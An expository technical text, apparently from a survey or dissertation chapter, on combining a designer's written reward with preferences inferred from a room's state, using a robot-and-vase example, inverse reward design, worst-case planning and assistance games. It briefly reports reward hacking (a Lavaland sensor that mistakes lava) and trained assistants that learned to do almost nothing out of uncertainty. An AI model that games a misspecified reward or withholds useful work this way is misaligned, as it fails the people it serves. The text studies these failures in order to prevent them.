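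These results are a good reason to centre the inference on the designer's reward when the new evidence concerns the task itself. In these simulations, a program with access to the true reward made the choices, so a choice that contradicted the starting reward showed a real mistake in it. In Alice's room, however, her absence from the purple door contradicts the instruction but doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

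*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) offers one way to allow for this. It also puts a Gaussian around the robot's current weights, and updates those weights when a person corrects the robot's movement. The size of the update depends on how probable it is that the correction relates to the features the robot knows. If it certainly doesn't, the weights stay the same. A robot in Alice's room could likewise discount the evidence about the purple door, on the grounds that where she happened to stand reveals little about where she wants the robot. If it discounted that evidence entirely, the prior-centred scheme and addition would give the same weights.

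### A separate width for each feature

The grid-world experiment used one σ for all the features, although some of the designer's weights are more trustworthy than others. The designer chose the 1 for the purple door deliberately, while the zero for broken vases is an oversight. With σ = 0.2 for the purple door and σ = 3 for the other two features, the weights in the example become (0.98, −0.72, 0.09). The way round then earns 4.90, staying earns 0.90 and the short way earns 0.38. The robot therefore does its task and spares the vase, which it did not do when the prior-centred scheme used either value of σ for every feature.

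Merker and colleagues build a prior of this kind from demonstrations. They keep the inferred centre and precision for features the person attended to, use a flat prior for features the person neglected, and hold features irrelevant to the task near zero. In simulation, starting from this prior improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot had asked only a few questions.

Sorting the features is harder with a designer's reward than with demonstrations. Merker and colleagues detect neglected features from the variation in the demonstrations and use a language model to judge which ones are irrelevant. A specified weight of zero doesn't show whether the designer forgot the feature or Alice doesn't care about it. If the robot treats every zero as an oversight, it follows the earlier rule and uses the state to infer the weight of every feature the designer left out, including the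 one for Alice's old errand at the black door.

Separate widths also don't make the robot less certain when the sources conflict. In this approximation, the posterior's standard deviation is 1/√(h + 1/σ²), which depends on neither m nor θ_spec. For the purple door at σ = 1, it is 0.89 whether the evidence from the state agrees with the designer's reward or contradicts it.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* shows that such a fixed spread can also cause problems when the rewards agree. Its Gaussian method treats both rewards as equally noisy copies of the true one. In the simulated kitchen, the designer's weight for cake was 1 and the state-inferred weight was about 0.1, so baking a cake was good under both. The combined distribution had a centre of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives a probability of about 22% that the true weight is negative. The planner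 that keeps options open therefore did not bake one.

In the dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah reverses the order of the two sources. The robot forms its prior from what it infers from the state, then updates that prior through further interaction with the person. Changing the order does not by itself change the result of Bayes' rule. But the robot now needs a model of how Alice chooses an instruction, given what she wants and the room she is in, and that model can account for people asking for things they do not already have.

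## Treating the designer's reward and the state as two pieces of evidence

The prior-centred scheme does not distinguish a zero the designer forgot about from one she intended. The robot could instead model how she chose the reward she wrote, just as RLSP models how Alice's actions left the room in its present state. The written reward and the state are then both evidence about the same unknown true reward, and the robot can combine them using Bayes' rule.

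### How a designer comes to write a reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that a designer writes a reward with particular environments in mind. She tests it there and keeps it if the robot behaves well, so it is good evidence about what she wants in those environments but poor evidence about anything they did not contain. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward from the written one and the environment she wrote it for.

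Suppose she tries the reward out in a test room. Let F_spec be the expected feature counts that a robot with the reward θ_spec produces there. If the true weights are θ, the probability that she writes θ_spec is

p(θ_spec | θ) = exp(β θ · F_spec) / Σ exp(β θ · F′)

where the sum runs over all the rewards she could have written, and F′ stands for the feature counts each would produce. This is the noisily rational human again, now choosing a reward function instead of an action. The number β measures her skill. At β = 0 she picks a reward at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one that leads to the best behaviour in the test room.

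The denominator, or normalising term, prevents a false inference. Suppose a hypothesis gives Alice one extra point per step, whatever the robot does. Over ten steps with β = 1, the extra points multiply the numerator by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, although the designer's choice is no evidence for them. They also multiply every term in the denominator's sum by e¹⁰, so the factor cancels.

The same term makes the calculation require a lot of computation, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first replaces the full sum with a random sample of rewards. The second sums over possible trajectories in the test room instead of over rewards. In effect, the robot works out what θ_spec would make it do there, treats that behavior as an expert demonstration seen β times, and runs ordinary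 inverse reinforcement learning.

This approach nearly removes the problem of units. The written reward affects the inference only through the behaviour it produces, and a robot that plans optimally behaves the same way in the test room whether the purple door is worth 1 point or 100. When the two rewards were added with λ = 1, the same change made the robot break the vase. The units still matter slightly in the 2017 model, because its robot plans with a little noise and larger weights reduce that noise.

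### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The researchers tested the robots on new maps that were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. One robot followed the written reward literally, while others used one of the two approximations. The researchers measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

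In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. A second version modelled reward hacking with two sensors that agreed on the designer's maps. On the new maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. Two harder versions had no lava feature. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The written reward came either from a regression on 1,000 sampled squares or from a classifier that covered only these three familiar terrains.

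Robots using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in the two simple versions, and the pattern was similar with the regression. With the classifier, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

The robots avoided lava because their planner judged each step by the worst of the sampled rewards. The inference alone would not have kept them out. The designer's maps contained no lava, so every lava weight explains her reward equally well. With a prior symmetric around zero, the average lava weight is still zero, and a robot that planned with the average reward would drive straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the worst case would also keep the robot away from a giant pot of gold. Inverse reward design identifies the features that the designer's reward gives no information about, but the robot needs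 another source of evidence to learn whether those features are good or bad.

### The joint posterior in Alice's room

A room that people have lived in can provide that information. If the written reward and the state are independent once θ is known, the two likelihoods multiply:

p(θ | θ_spec, s₀) ∝ p(θ) × p(θ_spec | θ) × p(s₀ | θ)

The robot starts with even odds between the earlier hypotheses that Alice is careful with the vase, so that each step with it broken lowers her reward by 0.4, and that she is indifferent to it. Seeing the vase intact multiplies the odds by 5.7 in favour of "careful". Suppose also that the designer knows what Alice wants and chose between the reward actually written and one that adds a vase penalty large enough to make the robot go around the vase.

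If the test room had no vase, both rewards produce the same behaviour there, so the designer was equally likely to write either, whatever Alice wants. The written reward is therefore no evidence about whether she cares about vases. The state is the only evidence, and the probability that Alice is careful is 0.85.

If the test room had the same vase in the same place, the designer's choice is informative.

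| Reward the designer could write | Robot's plan in the test room | True return if Alice is careful | True return if she is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a vase penalty (the one she wrote) | Short way | 3.4 | 7 |
| With a vase penalty | Way round | 5 | 5 |

With β = 1, the probabilities of the written reward are

p(θ_spec | careful) = e^3.4 / (e^3.4 + e^5) ≈ 0.17

p(θ_spec | indifferent) = e^7 / (e^7 + e^5) ≈ 0.88

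The likelihood ratio is 0.19, which almost exactly cancels the evidence from the state. The odds are now 5.7 × 0.19 ≈ 1.08, and the probability that Alice is careful is about 0.52.

The robot is almost as uncertain as it was before it had any evidence, and it should be, because two fairly strong pieces of evidence support opposite conclusions. By contrast, in the Gaussian approximation to the prior-centred scheme, the robot's uncertainty was the same whether or not the sources agreed.

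The two posteriors also lead to different behaviour. In the first case, a robot that plans with the average reward uses a vase penalty of 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34 per step, which is above the threshold of 2/9 (about 0.22), so it goes round the vase. In the second case, the average penalty is about 0.21, just below the threshold, so the robot breaks the vase.

These results depend on facts that a robot may have to guess. If it assumes a 50% chance that the test room had a vase, the probability that Alice is careful is 0.73. If the test room had a vase but the designer's software offered no way to penalise breaking it, she could only send the robot to the purple door or leave it where it was. She would almost certainly want to send it whether or not she is careful, so the missing penalty is almost no evidence and the probability returns to 0.85.

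### Using one posterior as the prior for the other

Inverse reward design needs a test environment separate from the place where the robot will work, whereas RLSP assumes a single environment that people have shaped. A robot that a designer trains in a workshop and then delivers to Alice's home would have both kinds of environment. Shah has suggested running inverse reward design in the workshop and using the resulting posterior as the prior for RLSP in the home. By Bayes' rule, this gives the same answer as multiplying the two likelihoods at once.

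The result is also a prior with a separate width for each feature, narrow for features whose weights made a difference in the workshop and wide for those that were not relevant there. In the previous section, someone had to judge which of the designer's zeros were oversights, but here we can infer part of the answer from the contents of the workshop.

Shah thinks the robot might then maximise the resulting reward without planning for the worst case. Alice's room is an example of how this could work. After a workshop without a vase, the probability that Alice is careful is still 0.5, the average penalty is 0.2, and a robot that plans with the average breaks the vase. Once the robot takes the state of her room into account, the average penalty rises to 0.34 and the same planner goes round the vase.

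Shah also explains why the idea is hard to test. In the environments built for inverse reward design, nobody has arranged things to suit themselves, so RLSP has nothing to learn from. In Lavaland, for example, a random process places the lava, so its position is no evidence of anyone's preferences. In the grid worlds of Shah and colleagues, Alice has already acted, but no designer first tried out a reward in another environment. A fair test would need both a designer who had done this and residents who had already acted, perhaps in a Lavaland where they had worn footpaths around the lava.

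### What Alice asks for depends on what she already has

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that someone who knew exactly what Alice wants could not predict her instruction any better by also looking at her room. This is false for household chores, because people ask for what the room lacks. The rules of probability give a version that is always correct:

p(θ_spec, s₀ | θ) = p(s₀ | θ) × p(θ_spec | θ, s₀)

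The only change is that the probability of the instruction now depends on the state of the room when Alice gives it. Suppose she can ask the robot to clean or to bring coffee. Coffee is worth 1 to her. Having a messy room cleaned is worth 3 if she likes order and nothing if she does not, and cleaning a room that is already clean is worth nothing in either case. With β = 1, she asks for coffee with these probabilities:

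| | Messy room | Clean room |
|---|---|---|
| Alice likes order | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Alice does not care about order | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A request for coffee made in a clean room is no evidence about whether the person asking cares about order. But if the robot computed the probabilities for a messy test room instead, it would treat the request as evidence of about 6 to 1 that she doesn't care, enough to cancel the 5.7 to 1 evidence from the clean room itself that she does. A robot that ignores how the request depends on the state of the room will therefore tend to underestimate how much frame conditions matter.

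The corrected term does not resolve every conflict, because a single θ still has to explain both Alice's old errand at the black door and her new instruction. A better model would give each source its own task and let them share only the frame conditions:

p(s₀ | θ_frame, old task) × p(θ_spec | θ_frame, new task, s₀)

The robot would then average over the old tasks Alice might have had. The vase example avoids this difficulty only because its two hypotheses are identical except for the vase.

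The result also depends on how the designer expects the robot to behave. Inverse reward design assumes that she expects it to follow her reward literally. If she knows that it also learns from the state, she has no reason to add a penalty for the test room with the vase. The robot would go around the vase there under either of the two rewards, because it infers an average penalty of 0.34 from the intact vase alone. The absence of a penalty in her reward is then no evidence about whether Alice is careful, and the probability that Alice is careful is 0.85 rather than 0.52.

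It is risky to assume that designers reason this way. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) compares robots that assume a person is pursuing reward with robots that assume she is choosing her actions to teach them. Milli proves that the first assumption is more robust to being wrong, and her experiments with human data support this.

### Several rewards and other kinds of evidence

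The same method can combine several written rewards. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward for each of several environments, instead of tuning one reward until it worked in all of them. They multiplied the likelihoods of these rewards and had the robot plan with the posterior mean. Thirty people wrote rewards for grid worlds, and sixty wrote them for a simulated robot arm working near a person and a vase. On average, participants needed 51.4% less time than with a single reward, and in new environments the robot lost 69.8% less true reward relative to the best possible plan. In the grid worlds, the method had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five features. This makes sense if each reward is informative only about the features in its own environment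 and the other rewards provide information about the rest.

These studies are good evidence that people can supply rewards for a robot to combine this way, although the participants were trying to reproduce a path the researchers showed them, not to express their own wishes. The method also assumes that the designer's errors in different environments are independent, which Ratner and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. Suppose a designer forgets the vase in five test rooms. Multiplying by the ratio of 0.19 five times leaves a probability of about 0.001 that Alice is careful, even with the evidence from her room. But if the designer never thinks about vases, the five omissions are one mistake, and the correct probability is much closer to 0.52.

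Jeon and colleagues show that many other signals fit the same formula, which they call reward-rational choice. Each signal is a noisily rational choice from a set of options. To interpret the choice, the robot needs to know the options and what behaviour each one stands for.

| Evidence | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward | Any reward the designer could have written | What the robot would do with it in the test environment |
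| Initial state | Any state the room could be in | The pasts that end in that state |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Standing still, or carrying on |

Each new signal adds another factor to the product, with its own β. Suppose the robot in the 0.52 case sets off towards the vase and Alice switches it off. She loses 3.4 points by doing this if she is careful and 7 if she is indifferent. With β = 1, she is unlikely to switch it off in either case, but about 35 times as likely to do so if she is careful. The probability that she is careful therefore rises from 0.52 to 0.97.

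Jeon and colleagues combined a written reward with other human feedback on a simulated robot arm, starting with 1,371 candidate sets of reward weights. A written reward that worked in two training environments left many candidates, some of which moved the arm badly in two new environments. After a person had improved one path and chosen between two others, all the remaining candidates produced the right motion in all four environments. This case study treated every choice as perfectly rational, so each one ruled out candidates completely, and a single mistake could have permanently ruled out the true reward.

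*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general reason to expect different sources to help each other. It defines a source's ambiguity by which rewards the source could never distinguish, even with unlimited data. It proves that if each of two sources can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot, the pair is strictly less ambiguous than either source alone. For example, a workshop without a vase cannot show whether Alice is careful or indifferent about vases, but her room can. If the workshop has a ramp and her home does not, the reverse is true for ramps. The paper also finds that most sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, and that data from several environments could help more. This favours combining a designer's tests with the state of a different place.

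The theorem assumes unlimited data and correct models of how people produce that data. A robot with one instruction and one state has neither, and in the 0.52 example the second source made the robot less certain.

### Where the weights went

The joint posterior has no λ. Learning without such a weight can also work with neural networks, as in MAVRL, the method that Baur and colleagues compared with averaging. MAVRL combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. For each state and action, a network predicts a bell curve of possible rewards. Training adjusts these curves to explain all the feedback at once while keeping them close to a prior. This is variational inference, which approximates a complicated posterior by a simpler distribution. Each type of feedback contributes the logarithm of its own likelihood, and nobody has to set weights between the types. In three grid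 worlds, MAVRL trained in about 5 seconds, and its results were comparable to or better than those of a method that samples from the posterior, which took about 155 seconds.

In principle, MAVRL can use any feedback with a known likelihood, but Baur and colleagues did not test it on written rewards or initial states. Those likelihoods are especially hard to compute. The likelihood of a written reward requires planning with every reward the designer could have written, and the likelihood of an initial state requires summing over possible pasts. They also found that in the grid worlds, one informative type of feedback often beat a mixture of several when the total amount of feedback was fixed.

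Instead of choosing λ, we now choose how rational to assume each source is. The table shows what happens in the test room with the vase as the robot assumes a more skilful designer. The second column gives the true return that such a designer loses on average through her mistakes if Alice is careful. The last column assumes the robot plans with the average reward.

| Designer's β | Average loss from her mistakes | Probability that Alice is careful | Robot's choice |
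|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Goes round |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | Goes round |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | Breaks the vase |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.18 | Breaks the vase |

The robot's choice changes at a β of about 0.9. Raising β makes the robot bolder, as raising λ does, but β describes something researchers can measure. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by fixing how much reward a person loses on average and assuming as little as possible beyond that, so each average loss corresponds to one value of β. Researchers could estimate β by giving designers rooms with a known true reward and scoring the reward functions they write, much as Ratner and colleagues did. The units of the true reward still matter, because β always multiplies θ.

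Getting β wrong can greatly reduce performance. When Baur and colleagues made the demonstrations noisier than the model assumed, MAVRL's score in the grid world with a cliff fell from 100 to 38, even though there was only one demonstration and the other three types of feedback were sound.

Alice's own β also matters, but in this example its effect is limited. An indifferent Alice would leave the vase intact on all five trips with probability 0.168, so even if a careful Alice never broke anything, the intact vase could multiply the odds that she is careful by at most 1/0.168, or about 6. The evidence from the designer's reward grows without limit as the designer's β increases. At β = 5, the designer is about 3,000 times as likely to leave out the penalty if Alice is indifferent as if she is careful. A robot that assumes a nearly perfect designer will therefore break the vase, however careful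 Alice has been on those five trips.

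## Acting and asking when the combined reward is uncertain

When the written reward and the state of Alice's room support opposite conclusions, the robot can assign a probability of only 0.52 to Alice being careful with the vase. Its action then depends on its decision rule as well as its beliefs.

A robot can be conservative for two reasons. It may go round the vase because its combined reward penalises breaking it, or because it doesn't know whether there should be a penalty and its decision rule favours caution. One can tell which reason applies by replacing the robot's possible rewards with their average and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The robot that stayed at the black door would still stay, because RLSP had added a reward for being there. The Lavaland robots would drive into the lava, because only their worst-case planner kept them out.

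### Acting on the average reward

Let F(π) be the expected feature counts of a policy π. If the robot will learn nothing more about θ while it acts, F(π) doesn't depend on θ, so

E[θ · F(π)] = E[θ] · F(π)

The policy with the highest expected return is therefore the best policy for the average reward, E[θ], and the spread of possible rewards around that average has no effect on what the robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they avoided planning with the expected reward because it would discard the uncertainty they had worked to compute.

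In Alice's room, the short way leaves the vase broken for nine steps, which lowers her reward by 3.6 if she is careful and does not change it if she is indifferent.

| Plan | Return if careful (0.52) | Return if indifferent (0.48) | Expected return | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Way round | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Short way, through the vase | 3.4 | 7 | 5.13 | 3.4 |
| Ask first, with a free and correct answer | 5 | 7 | 5.96 | 5 |

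If it cannot ask, a robot that maximises expected return breaks the vase, because the expected return is 5.13 if it breaks the vase and 5 if it doesn't. A robot certain that the penalty was 0.52 × 0.4 = 0.208 per step would also break it.

Now suppose there is only a 5.2% chance that Alice cares about the vase, but if she does, she loses 4 points for each step it is broken. The average penalty is still 0.208, so the robot still breaks the vase, even though this leaves Alice with a return of −29 about one time in nineteen. Making the robot more careful in this case requires changing its decision rule or letting it learn more before it acts.

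### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the rule. Their robot draws a sample of rewards from its posterior and chooses the plan whose return is highest under the least favourable reward in the sample:

choose the π that maximises min θ · F(π), over the sampled θ

In Alice's room, this rule favours going round, with 5 points against 3.4. The rule ignores how probable each reward is, so the robot would go round even if the chance that Alice cares were one in a thousand, as long as the sample contained that possibility. It would then give up 2 points almost every time for no benefit.

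The robot can look for the worst reward once for the whole plan or separately at each step. Searching at each step is more conservative. If Alice cares about either the vase or the rug but not both, it penalises damage to both. But it worked much better in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because their sample of rewards was limited. When the planner judges whole plans, it needs a single sampled reward that penalises every dangerous terrain to avoid them all, and the sample may not contain one.

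The worst case also depends on which outcome is assigned a return of zero. Adding a constant to every return under one possible reward doesn't change what Alice would prefer if that reward were true, but it can change which reward is worst for a given plan. The planner therefore needs a reference point. If the initial state is worth zero under every reward, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain, and in Alice's room it goes round the vase. The version that did best in a preliminary comparison in Lavaland instead measured each plan against the robot's behaviour in the designer's test environment. In the 0.52 example, the test room had the same vase in the same place, and the robot went through it. Compared with that plan, going round is 1.6 points better if Alice is careful and 2 points worse if she is indifferent, so its worst case is −2. The short way is the same as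 the reference plan, so its worst case is 0, and the cautious planner chooses it and breaks the vase. In choosing the reference point, the designer is again choosing between the status quo and the specified task.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, avoid the reference point by measuring losses. They consider every reward compatible with the feedback and choose the option whose greatest possible loss is smallest. In planning, a plan's loss under a given reward is how far it falls short of the best plan for that reward. The short way loses at most 1.6 points and the way round at most 2, so a robot with this rule also breaks the vase. If the robot may choose at random, it goes through the vase five times in nine, which limits its average loss to 0.89 whichever kind of person Alice is. When even the smallest worst-case loss is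 too large, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback. Their algorithm handles a narrower problem, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, and they tested it only in an illustrative experiment.

One way to combine the sources is to keep only the rewards that fit all of them. This works when each source is incomplete but correct. If the designer's reward and the preferences inferred from the state contradict each other outright, no reward fits both, and the robot has no reward to plan with.

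Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume less about the specified reward. They require only that it have a known correlation ρ with the true reward on the situations that some reference policy visits. They then maximise the return under the worst reward that meets this condition, which guarantees an improvement over the reference policy of at least

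ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(D − P²)

P is the new policy's average specified reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they visit. The result is in standard deviations of the true reward. If P = 1 and D = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46 when the correlation is 0.9. When the correlation is 0.4, the formula gives −0.52, so the robot would do better to keep to the reference policy.

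The formula covers only situations that the reference policy sometimes visits. In any other situation, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, so a robot whose reference policy was to stand at the black door would never leave it. To limit this caution, Liu and colleagues also describe a version for rewards that are linear in known features.

They tested the general version on simulated problems including traffic control, a pandemic and blood-sugar management, and the linear version on some of these, including the first two. An earlier method subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Their policies had better worst-case returns than that method's policies and remained competitive on the true reward. Part of the earlier method's weakness came from inaccurate estimates of which situations were unfamiliar, and it improved when its estimator was trained for longer. The linear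 version lost some of its advantage when the worst-case reward could use features missing from its list, as the true reward would in a home if the list had no entry for vases. Liu and colleagues had to search for a suitable ρ in each environment, and chose values from 0.3 to 0.9. They know of no principled way to choose it, so ρ presents the same difficulty as the tradeoff weight λ.

### What a question is worth

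If the robot could ask Alice whether she cares about the vase and get a correct answer without losing any reward, it would go around the vase if she did and take the short way if she did not. Its expected return would be 0.52 × 5 + 0.48 × 7 = 5.96. Without the answer, its expected return is 5.13, so asking can raise it by at most 0.83.

The proof about the average reward no longer applies because the robot's feature counts now depend on Alice's answer and therefore on θ, so the spread of possible rewards matters. In the example with a 5.2% chance of a severe penalty, the robot made the same choice without an answer and had the same expected return. A correct answer would raise that return to 6.90, so the question is worth 1.77, more than twice as much as before.

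With the mild penalty, the question's value depends as follows on the probability p that Alice is careful:

value = 1.6p, if p is below 5/9

value = 2(1 − p), if p is above 5/9

The value of asking is highest, at 0.89, when p is 5/9 and the two routes have the same expected return. This equals the smallest worst-case loss that Lazzati and Metelli's rule could guarantee. If the designer's test room had no vase, p would be 0.85 and the value of asking would be only 0.30. A robot therefore gains most from asking when its two sources nearly cancel out in their effect on the decision.

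Alice may answer incorrectly. If she is noisily rational with β = 1 when she chooses between the two routes, her answer is worth 0.58 instead of 0.83, assuming it is independent evidence. If she forgot about the vase when she wrote the reward and forgets it again now, her answer adds little. Each step of delay also takes 1 point from either route, so the robot should spend a step waiting for an answer in the severe case but not in the mild one.

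### Stopping before the vase

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* considers robots that must act before they know the true reward but may learn more later. It proposes that they do what is useful now while preserving option value, their ability to satisfy several possible rewards later. For example, a household robot shouldn't have to find out what colour Alice wants her walls before it bakes a cake.

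At each step, the rule compares an action with waiting. Let Q_θ(s, a) be the best return still attainable after action a if the true weights are θ. The expected loss of attainable value is

loss(s, a) = average over θ of max(Q_θ(s, wait) − Q_θ(s, a), 0)

The maximum with zero means that only losses count. If an action makes one possible reward easier to satisfy, this doesn't cancel the harm it does under another. The robot then chooses the action that maximises

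Q(s, a) − c × loss(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the value under the average reward and c is a conservatism weight that the designer sets.

The rule adapts an older method, attainable utility preservation, which subtracts a similar penalty from the reward itself. That penalty counts against any plan that includes an irreversible step, however late the step comes. Every plan for painting a wall includes applying the paint, which is irreversible, so a robot with a large penalty might not even fetch the brush. When the penalty applies only to the choice of the next action, the robot can fetch the brush, cover the furniture and stop just before it starts to paint, by which point it knows what it needs to ask.

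Suppose that both routes through Alice's room begin with the same step, and that the robot has taken it and now stands in front of the vase. With c = 1, the rule gives these scores:

| Action | Value under the average reward | Loss, mild penalty | Score, mild penalty | Loss, severe penalty | Score, severe penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the vase | 5.13 | 0.31 | 4.82 | 1.72 | 3.41 |
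| Turn aside and go round | 5.00 | 0.48 | 4.52 | 0.95 | 4.05 |
| Wait one step | 4.34 | 0 | 4.34 | 0 | 4.34 |

The robot breaks the vase under the mild penalty and waits under the severe one. Both choices are right if Alice answers during that one step, because an answer is worth the delay only in the severe case. Any c between about 0.7 and 2.5 gives the same two choices. Turning aside also loses time that an indifferent Alice would have wanted the robot to spend at the purple door.

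The rule doesn't depend on whether an answer is coming. If Alice has gone out, the robot with the severe penalty waits for five steps and then breaks the vase anyway, because by then it has too little time left to go round it. So a robot with this rule also needs to estimate how likely it is to learn something by waiting.

The right c varies from room to room, as λ does. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust a similar weight while the system runs. They raise it after each bad outcome and lower it after each good one, so that the rate of bad outcomes approaches a target the user chooses.

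### Choosing what to ask

To find useful questions, the robot can start from the features on which its two sources disagree. One way is to consider every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other, as *Combining reward information from multiple sources* suggests. In the earlier example of addition, the weights for the purple door, the broken vase and the black door were (1, 0, 0) in the specified reward and (0, −0.4, 0.05) in the state-inferred reward. The sources differ on all three features, so there are eight such rewards. Whenever the purple door has a weight of 1, the robot takes the short way if breaking the vase has no penalty and the way round if it does, whatever the weight for the black door. Alice has just told the robot to go to the purple door, so it only needs to ask about the vase.

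Comparing plans in this way is more reliable than comparing weights. Weights can differ merely because the two sources use different units.

The robot should also consider values between those of its two sources. The same paper describes an assistant that books flights for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The options are 1 dollar for 9 hours, 2 dollars for 5 hours, 6 dollars for 2 hours and 9 dollars for 1 hour. The cheapest flight is best according to one source and the fastest is best according to the other, but if Alice weighs a dollar and an hour equally, the 2-dollar flight is best. An assistant that only asked which of its two sources was right would never offer that flight. The paper's experiments did not test asking.

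*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) tests a method that replaces the designer's single choice of a reward function with a series of questions. In each one, the designer picks the best reward function from a small set, and the robot interprets the answer with the model from inverse reward design. Because each set contains only a few reward functions, the normalising term takes much less computation.

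Small questions also provide information that the original method cannot. A designer who can write any reward will choose one that produces the best behaviour, which reveals little about how she ranks other behaviours. Suppose the best flight in the training environment is a direct daytime one. Her reward will select it whether or not she minds flying overnight. If she can choose only between a reward that picks a cheap overnight flight and one that picks a more expensive daytime flight, her answer shows which flight she prefers.

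The method selects the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty about her answer if θ were known

The subtraction rules out questions whose answers are unpredictable only because Alice has no clear preference between the options. In another type of question, she sets the weights of a few features while the method fixes the other weights at informative values.

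Mindermann and colleagues simulated the designer's answers in a flight-booking task and a grid world with hot and cold objects, using 20 questions in each experiment. After these questions, the robots did better in new environments than robots using plain inverse reward design, and they often recovered the true reward completely. In one test, even randomly chosen small questions did better than the original method after as few as five answers. Choosing the questions actively improved the results much further than choosing them at random.

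These questions can only concern behaviour that is possible in the environment where the robot asks them. In a workshop without a vase, the robot could not learn from Alice's answers whether she cares about vases. It has to ask in her room, or describe her room to the designer. A question can also have high information gain but little value. Finding out exactly how much Alice likes the black door might be very informative, but the robot would do the same thing whatever she answered. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* adds that questions should be relevant and timely.

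### Assistance games

An assistance game combines acting and learning in one problem. A person and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows its weights θ. The robot chooses its actions based on everything it has seen, including how the person responds to it. It has a reason to ask, wait or watch whenever doing so raises the expected return, even without a separate weight for conservatism.

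The definition already has a place for evidence from the state. It draws the initial state and the person's weights together from one joint distribution, so finding the room in state s₀ can change the robot's beliefs before anyone acts:

starting belief: p(θ | s₀) ∝ p(θ) × p(s₀ | θ)

RLSP computes the last factor. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.52 that Alice is careful, and she then walks past the vase once without breaking it. As on her earlier trips, the chance of this is 0.99 if she is careful and 0.7 if she is not, so the probability that she is careful rises to about 0.61. This is above 5/9, so the robot goes round. One more observation of her ordinary behaviour changes the decision without the robot having to ask her a question.

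Solving such a game is hard because the robot has to plan over its own future beliefs. Earlier experiments had at most about ten possible goals, but Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In the game, set in a version of Minecraft, a player follows a plan to build a house from blocks, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. Both get 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each wrong one.

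Assistants trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did almost nothing. Early in training, an assistant places most of its blocks wrongly, so it learns to stop placing them. This caution comes from uncertainty, since the reward itself favours building. The algorithm AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the blocks in the hidden plan and the person's next move, and a search through possible sequences of moves uses these predictions to choose the assistant's action. With the same simulated player, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

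Laidlaw and colleagues then used a more realistic simulated player, which combined planning with imitation of recorded human games. The player needed an average of 245 actions to place and break blocks when working alone, 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant, and 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper.

They also tested the assistants with 16 people, each of whom built the same house once for practice and then once under each of four conditions in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others of the same kind. This is good evidence that a robot can act usefully while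 uncertain about the goal, at least when the goal is a building and every block is either right or wrong.

In 2026, Lazarski and Fisac, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, examined what happens when the robot's starting belief is wrong. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the person can place a block at the side or on top. Only the side will do for the first shape, while either will do for the second. The robot interprets the move as if the person were working alone, so it expects a block at the side with probability 1 for the first shape and 1/2 for the second. If its earlier probability for the first shape was b, seeing a block at the side raises it to

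b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2 and the robot builds the second shape. A person who wants the first shape cannot prevent this with any move at that point, however rational the robot believes the person to be.

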